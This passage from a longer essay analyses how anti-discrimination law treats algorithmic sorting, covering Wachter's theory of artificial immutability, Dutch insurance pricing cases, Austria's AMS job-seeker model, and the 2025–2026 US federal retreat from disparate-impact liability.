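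They admit that their proposal offers limited legal certainty. It is also unclear how much it would achieve. Cheap and accurate pricing is a legitimate aim, and the Dutch authority accepted much the same defence in Dazure's case, so courts would probably hear many challenges and then reject them. They might refuse to hear some others at all. The proposal relies on judges to add only grounds that resemble the named ones, yet it is also meant to let people contest the use of a postcode or a brand of car directly. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights, who work with such a list, found that the length and type of an employment contract did not resemble the named grounds closely enough. They might well find the same about the letter in a house number, unless the new clause required them to hear the case.

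## The view that groups created by algorithms need legal protection

Anti-discrimination law can leave out people whom an algorithm has grouped by house number or scrolling speed, even where judges may add to the list of protected attributes. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, argues that the law should cover them. She spends most of the article showing that existing theories of discrimination do not support this view, then offers one that would.

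### Groups that people can and cannot understand

Dog owners, video gamers, gamblers and single parents are groups that anyone can understand and that a person could have thought of without a computer. Advertisers and firms that personalise prices already use such categories. Wachter worries that software leads to new uses for them. If a lender's data linked gaming to lower earnings, the lender could refuse a loan to someone labelled a "gamer".

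Other groups make no sense to people at all. Sometimes the cause is the input, such as single pixels in a photo or the path of a mouse across a web page. In other cases the inputs are ordinary but the rule for dividing people is not. For instance, software can cluster social media users by how often they use certain familiar words, with boundaries that no person would draw. The invented lender's cluster 14 lies somewhere in between. A clerk could roughly describe its members as midnight applicants with old phones, but could not say why one such applicant fell inside the cluster and another outside.

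Wachter assumes that neither kind of group correlates with a listed ground. She does this to isolate the people who have no claim, since protecting a group that works as a proxy for a listed ground requires no new theory.

But she also writes that links between algorithmic groups and protected groups are rare in practice, though she mostly gives good reasons to think that they are hard to prove. A claimant would have to find out that the group exists, who is in it and how it affects, say, women compared with men. A firm can also mix people so thoroughly that the harm to women no longer shows. A link that nobody can prove may still exist, and if there are many of those, access to companies' data would help the people concerned more than a new theory of harm.

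### Three routes that fail

Wachter does not expect the EU's court to add algorithmic groups to the directives' closed list. The court has refused to add obesity, and in *Parris* (2016) it declined even to combine two grounds already on the list. David Parris's pension scheme at Trinity College Dublin paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris could not have met that condition, because civil partnerships were not yet legal when he reached that age. The court held that if there was no discrimination by age alone or by sexual orientation alone, combining the two could not create a new category of discrimination. A court this cautious is unlikely to protect groups such as dog owners, so Wachter makes a theoretical case for protection instead.

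She first applies the usual criteria for a protected ground. Owning a dog is a choice, but it is not as central to a person's life as religion, and a pattern of clicks is neither inborn nor really chosen. Under a relevance test, every group that a system finds would be acceptable, even people who like the colour green, if they turned out to repay their loans.

Wachter tests for stigma with ten questions by the legal scholar Iyiola Solanke. They include whether a label has a long history, whether the people who bear it have little social power, and whether it blocks their access to key resources. Dog owners do not meet most of these criteria. Members of a pixel group are not socially salient, may not know that they belong to it, may leave it within a week, and do not remain members when they go from the bank to a job interview. But Wachter accepts that an understandable group, such as gamers,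 could qualify later if it began to suffer lasting and widespread disadvantage.

Her next attempt starts from what makes discrimination wrong. The philosopher Deborah Hellman says it demeans people, and the legal theorist Larry Alexander says it treats them as having less moral worth. Wachter thinks all the main accounts assume that the discriminator feels morally superior. A bank that charges dog owners more does not look down on them, and it may not even know that its system has singled them out.

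This is the least convincing of her three rejections. Benjamin Eidelson, whom she discusses at length, says the wrong lies in failing to respect someone as an individual who makes her own choices. He says this can happen with race, weight or even a favourite colour, whether or not anyone has stigmatised the group before. On his account, a bank could wrong a customer by refusing her because of her web browser, even if nobody at the bank felt any contempt.

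The third route is through the aims of anti-discrimination law, which many scholars think should close the gap between a disadvantaged group and its counterpart, such as the gap between women and men. A claimant therefore usually needs a comparator, someone in a similar position who was better off. A comparator is hard to identify for people grouped because their photos share a pattern of pixels. Everyone else is defined only by lacking that pattern, and next month's model may divide people differently.

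Theorists of equality, liberty and dignity disagree about much, but most want people to have access to work, education, credit and housing so that they can direct their own lives. Wachter builds on this shared aim. An algorithm can deny people that access even when nobody is prejudiced and no group is favoured. In her view, the harm is the same as in ordinary discrimination, and only the way it happens is new.

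### Artificial immutability

Laws restrict decisions based on race or age partly because people cannot change these characteristics. Wachter argues that an automated system can make a changeable trait just as fixed in practice. For example, a borrower could scroll through a website more slowly, but he cannot use this to his advantage if he does not know that the lender considers scrolling speed or which speed it prefers. Wachter calls this artificial immutability and traces it to five sources.

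Opacity means that people lack information about the data, the groups or the threshold for a decision. Vagueness remains when a bank discloses that Facebook friends count but not which friends help, or how much. Instability arises when a system keeps learning, so its rules may have changed by the time anyone has adapted to them. Involuntariness and invisibility apply to data that people give off without noticing, such as the eye movements and sweat that interview software can record. The last source is the lack of a social concept. No language has a word for people who share a certain sequence of clicks, so those people cannot attach any meaning to belonging to that group.

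Wachter contrasts these with four marks of a good decision criterion: stability, transparency, empirical coherence, and ethical and normative acceptability. School grades come fairly close to meeting all four, despite their biases. A pupil who hopes to study medicine knows that grades count, can expect them to count in three years, and can see how they relate to studying. Wachter defines empirical coherence as a proven, or at least intuitive, connection to the decision, and she does not accept correlation alone. She values transparency only as far as it gives people control, and an applicant who learns that a camera is tracking her eyes still has little control over how they move.

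Wachter first says that criteria should rest solely on characteristics within a person's control, but then allows exceptions, such as requiring pilots to have good eyesight. She leaves open when the use of an artificially immutable trait is justified. Her theory would therefore give people grounds for a complaint without settling whether the complaint should succeed.

She relies for that on a "right to reasonable inferences", which she and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed earlier. Before using a system, a firm would have to explain why its data are an acceptable basis for the inference and why the inference is relevant to the decision. It would also have to show that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards.

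### The letter in a Dutch house number

The Dutch consumers' association, Consumentenbond, compared 31 insurers in the province of Utrecht. DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015) reports that 17 of them used general postcodes and seven of those also used the postcode's letters. Three insurers, SNS Reaal, BLG Wonen and Vivat, also used the letter after the house number. In The Hague, a man at number 83A paid €105 more than his neighbour at number 83 for the same car insurance.

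SNS Reaal declined to give a reason, citing competition. Another insurer, ASR, said that premiums differ within a street that has different sorts of housing. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the companies had found more accidents among past customers with such addresses.

| Wachter's test | The letter in the house number |
|---|---|
| Opacity | Present: SNS Reaal would not explain the difference |
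| Vagueness | Present: ASR mentioned housing but gave no weights |
| Instability | No sign of it |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | Partly present: customers knowingly give their address but do not see how the insurer uses it |
| Lack of a social concept | Absent: everyone knows what a flat is |
| Stable | Probably |
| Transparent | No |
| Empirically coherent | Unclear: presumably a correlation, with no published cause |
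| Ethically acceptable | Disputed |

The example fits only part of the theory, and Wachter does not say how many of the five sources are enough. If opacity alone is enough, most private prices rest on artificially immutable traits, because shops seldom publish how they set prices. If all five are necessary, the theory does not help the man at 83A. The fourth mark does not settle his case either, because he and the insurer disagree about whether the surcharge is ethically acceptable.

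He can still buy his insurance elsewhere, a kind of control that is missing from the theory. Of the 31 insurers, 28 ignored the letter. The Dutch insurers' association relied on this point in its answers to the current-affairs programme EenVandaag. It said that full transparency about premiums was neither necessary nor possible in a competitive market, and that a choice of insurers with different premiums mattered most to consumers. This is a decent answer as long as insurers price differently and customers compare them, but it would fail if all 31 bought the same model from the same supplier.

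### Inequality, irrelevance and error

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe three ways in which sorting can be unfair even when it has nothing to do with a listed ground. They imagine an electricity company that looks at customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode area and were born between 1981 and 1987. Over five years, 5% of them disappeared owing an average of €1,000. The company now demands a deposit of €1,000 from everyone in the group and €100 from other customers. They stipulate that the group has the same mix of sexes, ages and ethnicities as the whole country, but admit that this is far-fetched (a group born within seven years can hardly have the country's mix of ages).

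The first harm is that such sorting can deepen inequality. If the people in this group are mostly poor, those least able to pay €1,000 have to pay it. An American online shop charged rural customers more than city customers, probably because people in cities could easily walk to a competitor. City dwellers are richer on average, so richer people tended to pay less. The shop's staff may not have intended this.

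Criteria can also seem irrelevant to the people they affect. A customer may accept that a lender checks her salary but resent paying more because of the make of her car, and drivers in The Hague may not see how a house number relates to driving. The authors claim only that people may find this unfair. This doesn't show that it is unfair, since a criterion can seem irrelevant and still track a real difference in cost.

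The remaining harm is that a prediction about a group can be wrong for some of its members. In the example, Alice belongs to the electricity company's group but has never missed a payment. The prediction may be accurate for the group as a whole, but it is wrong for her and the rest of the 95% who pay. Each of them has to put down a deposit 20 times the average expected loss of €50 per customer. A smaller deposit, or an exemption for people with a good payment record, would help Alice more than adding her car to the list of protected grounds.

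Both authors stress that these harms also overlap with ordinary discrimination. Poverty often correlates with skin colour, and a model may make more mistakes about a minority because it has less data about its members.

### Whether this is discrimination at all

Many theorists would answer Wachter that unfair sorting is discrimination only if it adds to the subordination of a group. The legal philosopher Tarunabh Khaitan requires disadvantage that is lasting and substantial and usually affects more than one area of life. Sophia Moreau holds that harming a random set of people may be wrong, and may even fail to treat them as equals, without being wrongful discrimination in the legal sense. On this view, the man at 83A has a grievance about prices, which it would be misleading to class with a landlord's refusal to let to Black tenants.

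Eidelson's counterexample is the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars employers and health insurers from discriminating against people because of their genes. Americans had no tradition of despising carriers of a particular gene, but Congress protected them anyway. This shows that a history of stigma is not necessary for legal protection. The example gives less support for protecting cluster 14, because genetic information is lasting and can be named in a statute, whereas the cluster may vanish when the lender next updates its model.

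Wachter also cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who have a better reply for short-lived groups. They see no general moral problem in one employer's arbitrary choice, because the applicant can apply to another. But when many employers use the same system, its quirks can exclude the same person everywhere, and exclusion on that scale needs a justification. This explains why an arbitrary rule can matter without any history behind it. It also limits the claim, since a surcharge at three insurers out of 31 is far from exclusion on that scale.

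### Whether anyone can predict without forming groups

A more practical objection is that every prediction sorts people into groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that nobody can measure an individual's insurance risk, so nobody can check whether a premium is proportional to it. An insurer can only observe how often people with similar features have accidents. If it stops using one feature, it groups its customers differently.

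Removing a group also shifts costs to other customers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and 100 of them pay €105 extra because of a letter in their address. If it drops the surcharge and spreads the €10,500 over everyone, those 100 each save €94.50 and the other 900 each pay €10.50 more. That may well be fairer, but the 900 would then pay more because of their neighbours' accidents, which they cannot control either.

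Wachter can reply that she wants firms to justify the features they use, not to stop making predictions. Eidelson's account suggests that a justification might include reasonable attention to evidence about the particular person. An insurer that knows a customer has driven for 20 years without a claim should weigh that record against the letter in his door number. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that such evidence takes time and money to collect, and that relying on statistics does not violate anyone's right to be treated as an individual. His first objection has force when the evidence is expensive to collect, but a car insurer usually has the claims history already.

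Wachter's demand for control is most reasonable for criteria where people who change the feature also change the risk. Paying off a debt, for example, changes a borrower's ability to repay, so it can remain a useful criterion after everyone knows about it. But if the invented lender announced that it refuses midnight applicants, they would apply at noon and be no more likely to repay. The time of application would then stop predicting repayment, so the lender has a reason to keep the criterion secret.

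### Data-protection and sector rules

One can agree with Wachter about the harm and still doubt that anti-discrimination law is the right remedy. European data-protection law applies to personal data whatever group a person belongs to, and her own proposal for a right to reasonable inferences grew out of work in that field. Joshua Brand and his fellow Télécom Paris researcher Gornet heard her present the theory in 2022 and published comments that support this doubt. Brand wrote that a borrower's browser might accurately explain why a bank refused a loan but would not be a valid reason for refusing it. A duty to give valid reasons would protect the borrower without anyone having to decide whether users of that browser are a protected group.

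Industry regulators can go further because they can demand figures that no customer could obtain. *Een eerlijke premie voor loyale verzekerden* (2025), a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, looked for insurers that charge loyal customers more. The AFM collected 47.7 million policy records for 2021 to 2023 from 18 insurers with 31 brands. For each policy, it divided the premium by the insurer's own estimate of the cost. It then compared customers of nine years or more with customers in their second year, and counted a brand as charging loyal customers more if the ratio was at least 5% higher for them.

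In 2023, almost half of the brands met that definition for at least one product. Between 19% and 30% met it for the three types of car insurance and 23% for home contents, while only one brand met it for liability insurance. The pattern hardly appeared in the market average because other brands took lower margins from their loyal customers. The AFM told the insurers concerned that taking higher margins from loyal customers may breach their duty to weigh customers' interests when designing products, and it did not need to find that loyalty resembles race or religion to do so.

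But the rule that protects loyal customers would probably not protect the man at 83A. The AFM objects when a premium rises without a rise in expected cost or another sound reason, and an insurer with accident data could argue that the letter in his house number predicts cost. Individual complaints may not help either. A customer of the insurer FBTO complained to Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services, about a 19% increase in a car premium. Kifid's committee rejected the claim in November 2024, following its settled practice of not judging whether premiums are reasonable (Kifid, 2024). Sector rules therefore work well where a regulator has the power and the will to act, but they leave a gap elsewhere that a general right to reasons could fill.

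### Evidence of lasting harm

The AFM's figures are the best evidence in this debate that an unlisted group has paid more on a large scale. The harm can also last for decades if a customer stays with the same insurer. But loyal customers are an imperfect example of an algorithmic group. The AFM's consumer survey found that older people and people with less education or lower incomes switch insurers less often. Age is a listed ground in many laws, though the EU directives do not cover it in insurance.

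There is less evidence about other groups. Wachter mentions lenders that consider scrolling speed or capital letters on a form, and job applicants who did better if they applied through the Chrome browser. Her sources for these are mostly press reports from 2012 and 2013, which can show that firms used or considered odd criteria, but not how often the same people lost out or for how long. The €105 figure from The Hague compares two neighbours and does not show who usually lives at addresses with a letter. The American shop's rural customers were poorer than average, so their case is as much about poverty as about algorithms. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius had to invent their example, and none of the real ones here establishes lasting harm to a group that matches no listed ground.

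The lack of evidence does not show that such harm is rare. People who do not know that a system has grouped them cannot complain about it, and auditors mostly compare the groups that the law names. A group that dissolves after a month is hard to study, though its members may already have lost a loan or a job. It is even harder to prove that a group has no link to a protected ground. To show that cluster 14 matches no listed ground, the lender would have to know the religion, disabilities and sexual orientation of all 340 applicants in it.

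## The view that decision systems should not use protected attributes

Wachter wants the law to protect more groups than it lists. A much older view is that decision-makers should stop sorting people even by the groups already listed. Under this view, a lender, school or welfare office should treat each applicant as if it did not know their race, sex or religion. American lawyers call this principle anticlassification because it rules out classifying people by such traits at all, no matter who benefits.

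The principle applies even when the trait predicts the outcome. Suppose the invented lender is right to put a weight of 0.5 on being a man, because men default more often than women with the same debts and time in the job. Deleting the column then makes the scores slightly less accurate and costs the lender money, but supporters of the principle accept that cost.

### Reasons to ignore a trait that predicts

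A group's average reveals little about any one member. Suppose 6% of young men and 4% of young women make a claim on their car insurance in a year. The men are 50% more likely to claim, which matters a great deal to an insurer. But in about 90 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of one man and one woman, the two will have the same record, nearly always because neither claimed. In about four pairs, only the woman will have claimed.

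The US Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department's pension plan took about 15% more from women's pay than from men's, because women on average live longer and so draw their pensions for longer. Nobody disputed that average, but the Court held that the plan violated Title VII because the statute protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man.

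A lender that uses months in the job also judges applicants by an average, and many people who started work last month repay their loans. This argument alone is therefore not enough to justify removing protected attributes while keeping time in the job. Its supporters need a further reason, usually that people cannot change their protected attributes or that employers and governments have a long record of misusing them.

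Another worry is that official categories deepen the divisions they record. In a 1989 case about racial quotas for building contracts, Justice O'Connor warned that racial classifications can encourage ideas of inferiority and lead to racial hostility. In Rwanda, the extreme example, the Belgian colonial administration put "Hutu" or "Tutsi" on identity cards in the 1930s, and killers at roadblocks used the cards to choose their victims in 1994. This is a serious argument against a public register of ethnicity, but a weaker one against a model coefficient that neither the bank clerk nor the applicant sees, though collecting the data on a form might cause some of the same harm.

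The most practical reason is that a ban on an input is easy to state and check. An inspector can find out whether the lender uses sex by reading the list of columns. To decide whether the lender's 650 approvals for women and 785 for men are unlawful, the inspector needs to know everyone's sex, choose a measure, decide how large a gap is too large, and judge the lender's reasons for counting months in the job. Checking the list for sex is less useful if other columns carry the same information.

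Few legal systems apply the principle to every protected attribute. Disability law requires employers to consider disability, because an employer that has to provide a ramp or a screen reader must know who needs one. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders include age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as age does not count against elderly applicants.

### St George's medical school

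Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a case from a 1988 report by Britain's Commission for Racial Equality. In the 1980s an employee of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to sort applications. He wanted to remove inconsistencies, so he studied the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program until its decisions matched theirs. To do this he had to give negative weights to women and to applicants who were not white. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. The commission concluded that the school had discriminated illegally, but also that the program only repeated what the selectors were already doing.

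The case is good evidence that investigators can check whether a program follows a ban on inputs. The selectors had left no written record of their prejudice, while the program contained it as numbers that an investigator could read. But the application form did not ask about race. The program inferred it from surname and place of birth, so a rule against using a column headed "race" would not have covered this.

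The St George's program is also easy to condemn. Its weights predicted what biased selectors would do, and nobody showed that they predicted who would make a good doctor. One can object to the program on those grounds without accepting that a school should ignore a trait that does predict who would make a good doctor.

### Insurance prices for women and men

Insurance is a harder case, because sex does predict some of the costs. A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge women and men the same, but let governments make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and in March 2011 the European Court of Justice struck down the directive's exception, with effect from 21 December 2012.

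The court ruled on the narrow ground that an exception with no end date could indefinitely defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment, so the insurers could lose even if their statistics were correct.

Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court, had argued more broadly that how long people live and how often they crash depends on their work, diet, smoking and driving habits. These are harder to find out than a customer's sex, but she did not think convenience justified using sex instead. She pointed out that no one would accept this if the trait were race. Her argument is more persuasive for car accidents than for life expectancy, where biology probably explains part of the difference between men and women.

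The ruling covers only sex, so a car insurer in the EU may still charge a driver of 20 more than a driver of 50, although people have no more control over their age than over their sex. One defence is that everyone who lives long enough gets the lower price of middle age, whereas under sex-based pricing a man would pay the male price all his life. The ruling may not have brought the two sexes' premiums together, because insurers kept using other variables, such as occupation, that differ between women and men.

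### Austria's job-seeker model

From 2016 the Austrian public employment service, AMS, developed a model to estimate each job-seeker's chance of finding work. It planned to require its advisers to use the model from January 2021, according to *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), a ruling by the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the country's highest administrative court. Like the invented lender's classifier, the model was a logistic regression, as *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) notes. *Information That Matters* (2024) lists inputs including sex, three age bands and three citizenship groups, alongside education, health, occupation, the local labour market and work history. The model also counted caring responsibilities, but only for women.

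In 2018 Synthesis Forschung, the firm that built the model, published one version of the formula. The formula estimated a person's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. These are some of its coefficients, each relative to an Austrian man under 30 in good health.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
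| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |

A completed apprenticeship added 0.27 and a school-leaving certificate only 0.01, according to the Austrian news site Kontrast.at. The formula started from 0.10. With every other feature at its starting value, a young Austrian man scored 52% and a young Austrian woman 49%, or 45% if she had care duties. At age 50, the man scored 35% and a woman without care duties 32%. Age therefore mattered much more than sex, and citizenship of a non-EU country hardly mattered on its own.

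The AMS used the scores to divide people into three segments. Kontrast.at reports that in 2017, about 50,000 of 340,000 unemployed people would have been in the segment with high chances, 170,000 in the middle and 120,000 at the bottom. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) describes a plan to concentrate support on the middle segment and give the other two less. The 0.14 deduction from a woman's score could therefore get her more help with her job search, by moving her from the top segment to the middle, or less help, by moving her from the middle to the bottom.

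Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, defended the coefficients as a description of how the labour market treats women. That description may well have been accurate, but if sex predicts unemployment partly because employers discriminate, a state that gives a woman less training because of that prediction adds to the disadvantage. Xenidis cites research that found the prototype discriminated against groups including single mothers and job-seekers with a migration background. A strict believer in anticlassification would delete the coefficient for sex even if that left women with fewer training places, whereas someone who cares only about results would first want to know how many women gained a place and how many lost one.

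No court settled that dispute, because the litigation was about data protection. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority stopped the project and demanded a basis in statute, according to netzpolitik.org's *Datenschutzbehörde stoppt Jobcenter-Algorithmus*. A federal court soon lifted the ban, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside in December 2023. In 2025 the federal court annulled the ban permanently. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that by then the AMS had already had to delete the model's data, and that the project is over.

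### From inputs to effects in US federal policy

Since *Griggs*, Title VII has covered disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. The current US government thinks that liability for disparate impact undermines the ban on disparate treatment, because employers who can be held liable for racial disparities will start choosing people by race to avoid them.

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* quotes the order's criticism of a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination whenever outcomes differ between races or sexes.

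Under Title VII, a gap in outcomes is not enough to make an employer liable, so this criticism overstates the law. The claimant has to trace the gap to a particular practice. The employer can then win by showing that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, unless the claimant identifies an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap that the employer refuses to adopt. Still, proving this defence in court costs money, and a cautious employer may prefer to avoid the gap.

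### The textual argument about credit

The order's most direct result for classifiers is the consumer finance bureau's ECOA rule, published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. Under the rule, ECOA does not contain an effects test, but a neutral criterion is still discriminatory if a lender intends it as a proxy.

The CFPB bases this mainly on the statute's wording. In its 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, provided this reading suits the law's purpose. Title VII meets this test because it forbids practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status. ECOA forbids creditors to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a listed ground, and the bureau reads those words as referring to the creditor's reasons. It also fears that lenders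 will consider prohibited traits when designing policies, to protect themselves from claims, or will hold back cheaper methods because they cannot tell how these will affect each group.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues against the rule. It notes that federal regulators jointly accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA in 1994, and that Congress has amended the Act several times without objecting to the effects test. It also argues that *Griggs* had approved the phrase "on the basis of". This argument is weak, because the phrase in *Griggs* is the Court's own and Title VII uses "because of". The history is a better argument, particularly as the Senate committee named *Griggs* as a guide in 1976, but judges who put the text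 first may give that history little weight.

Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means and do not defer to the agency that administers it, so they need not give much weight to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's view. A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and ask the judge to reject the bureau's new reading.

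The same rule contains a purer case of anticlassification. ECOA allows special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to people who would otherwise struggle to get them. For-profit lenders could once define eligible borrowers by race or sex. They may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex for this, so a bank cannot run a loan scheme for Black business owners. The restriction bans an input regardless of its effects, so it applies to lenders who want to help a disadvantaged group as well as those who want to exclude one.

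Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair housing groups filed the first in the federal court in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them poorly, that its cost-benefit analysis broke federal law, and that its acting director had no authority to issue the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule.

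On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. They object to ending the effects test, limiting special programmes and narrowing the ban on discouraging people from applying. The first case was still running then, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

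### The constitutional argument about employment

The CFPB mentioned doubts about whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional but did not resolve them. Seven weeks later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives federal agencies legal advice, resolved them for employment in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office starts from the premise that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. It argues that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not push employers to do so either. It also argues that because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, an employer that is liable for effects alone will end up considering race when hiring.

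The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The New Haven, Connecticut, fire department used an exam to choose whom to promote. White firefighters did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The firefighters who lost their chance of promotion sued and won.

*Ricci* shows that fear of liability can make an employer act on race. But the firefighters won under Title VII as it already stood, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case. The statute therefore already prohibited the behaviour that worries the government. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that employers feel the pressure even where they would not be liable. That is plausible, but one city's decision does not show how common such reactions are.

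The opinion advises reading Title VII so narrowly that disparate-impact claims would remain available only as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent to discriminate. An employer would only need to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related from the start. Claimants would have to prove, with specific evidence, that the practice itself caused the disparity between groups and that an alternative would work equally well with less disparate impact.

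This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power required workers to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and not simply the motives. The Office rightly points out that Duke Power had strictly segregated its jobs and introduced a new test the day Title VII took effect, so hidden intent was a serious possibility, but the Court did not give this as the reason for its ruling.

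The opinion is also hard to reconcile with its own rule about alternatives. It treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Yet it keeps the part of Title VII under which an employer can be held liable for refusing a practice with less racial impact. An employer that adopts such a practice because it has less racial impact seems to do what the opinion forbids.

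The low standard of justification matters most for a classifier, because an employer could defend almost any predictive feature as a rational way to find good workers. Under the stricter reading, the employer would have to show that the feature is more closely connected to the job.

The opinion's direct target was the guidelines on hiring tests that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines treat a test with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review.

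### Transport, schools and the Federal Trade Commission

Other agencies have taken similar steps. On 10 June 2026 the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding the disparate-impact part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

The Education Department followed on 23 July, removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the change took effect at once, without public comment. The rule had mainly applied to school discipline, since Black students are more likely to face suspension or expulsion. The department argued that schools had been balancing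 punishments by race for fear of enforcement. Sixty civil rights and education groups answered in a joint letter that discrimination is not always explicit.

The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases on 7 August. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency's reasons were that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race.

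These steps differ in how much protection they remove. Under Title VI, the regulations were the main federal protection against unjustified effects, because the Supreme Court has read the statute itself as banning only intentional discrimination. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court also held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations. A parent who thinks a school's neutral discipline policy unfairly harms Black pupils therefore depended on the department to enforce them, which it will no longer do.

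### What the federal policy leaves standing

Title VII is different, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A Justice Department opinion can stop the EEOC from pursuing such cases, but it does not amend the law or end private claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. A rejected job applicant can still sue an employer over its screening software, though she will have to pay for experts that the EEOC might once have supplied.

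The Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages and other loans secured on a home, also still covers disparate impact, because the Supreme Court has read it that way. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but that would not overturn the Court's ruling. If the invented lender refused a woman a mortgage, she could therefore challenge its use of months in the job under federal law, but for a car loan she would first have to persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread ECOA.

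State law fills part of this gap. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, and those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are strong. In response to the federal change, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. A national lender may therefore have to keep testing its results by sex and race for its New York customers, regardless of federal requirements.

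In September 2026 the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states published their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. Smith (2026) notes in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that the guidance covers housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare. The attorneys general say that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute, and that disparate-impact liability is constitutional. The guidance creates no new rights, so its practical value is their promise to enforce existing ones.

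The attorneys general and the Office of Legal Counsel both accept the use of disparate impact to "smoke out" disguised discrimination, and both use that phrase. The attorneys general think the law should also remove unnecessary barriers that nobody intended, but the federal government disagrees. Most disputes about classifiers involve such unintended barriers. A lender that trains a model on old repayment records, for example, usually does not intend to disadvantage women.

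The textual argument concerns only the wording of federal statutes, but the constitutional argument also applies to state laws, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states directly. If the Supreme Court accepted that liability for effects pressures employers and lenders into making unlawful racial decisions, state laws that impose such liability would be as vulnerable as Title VII. The Court left the question open in *Ricci*, where Justice Scalia predicted that it would eventually have to decide.

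## The view that protected attributes are needed to find and correct discrimination

People who hold this view judge a system by its results for protected groups. A rule that never mentions sex can still shut out women, and nobody can measure that effect without knowing which people are women. The underlying principle, which American lawyers often call antisubordination, is that the law should stop practices that keep some groups below others, even if those practices don't sort people by race or sex.

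The hypothetical lender knew that its classifier approved fewer women than men only because it had kept a record of each borrower's sex for testing. Without those records, the gap would have been just as large but much harder to find, including for the women it refused, since each saw only the decision on her own application.

### The three steps that grew out of *Griggs*

In the US, the main legal tool for this view is the disparate-impact claim, which goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company's diploma and test requirements applied to workers of every race at its power station in Draper, North Carolina. But in the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

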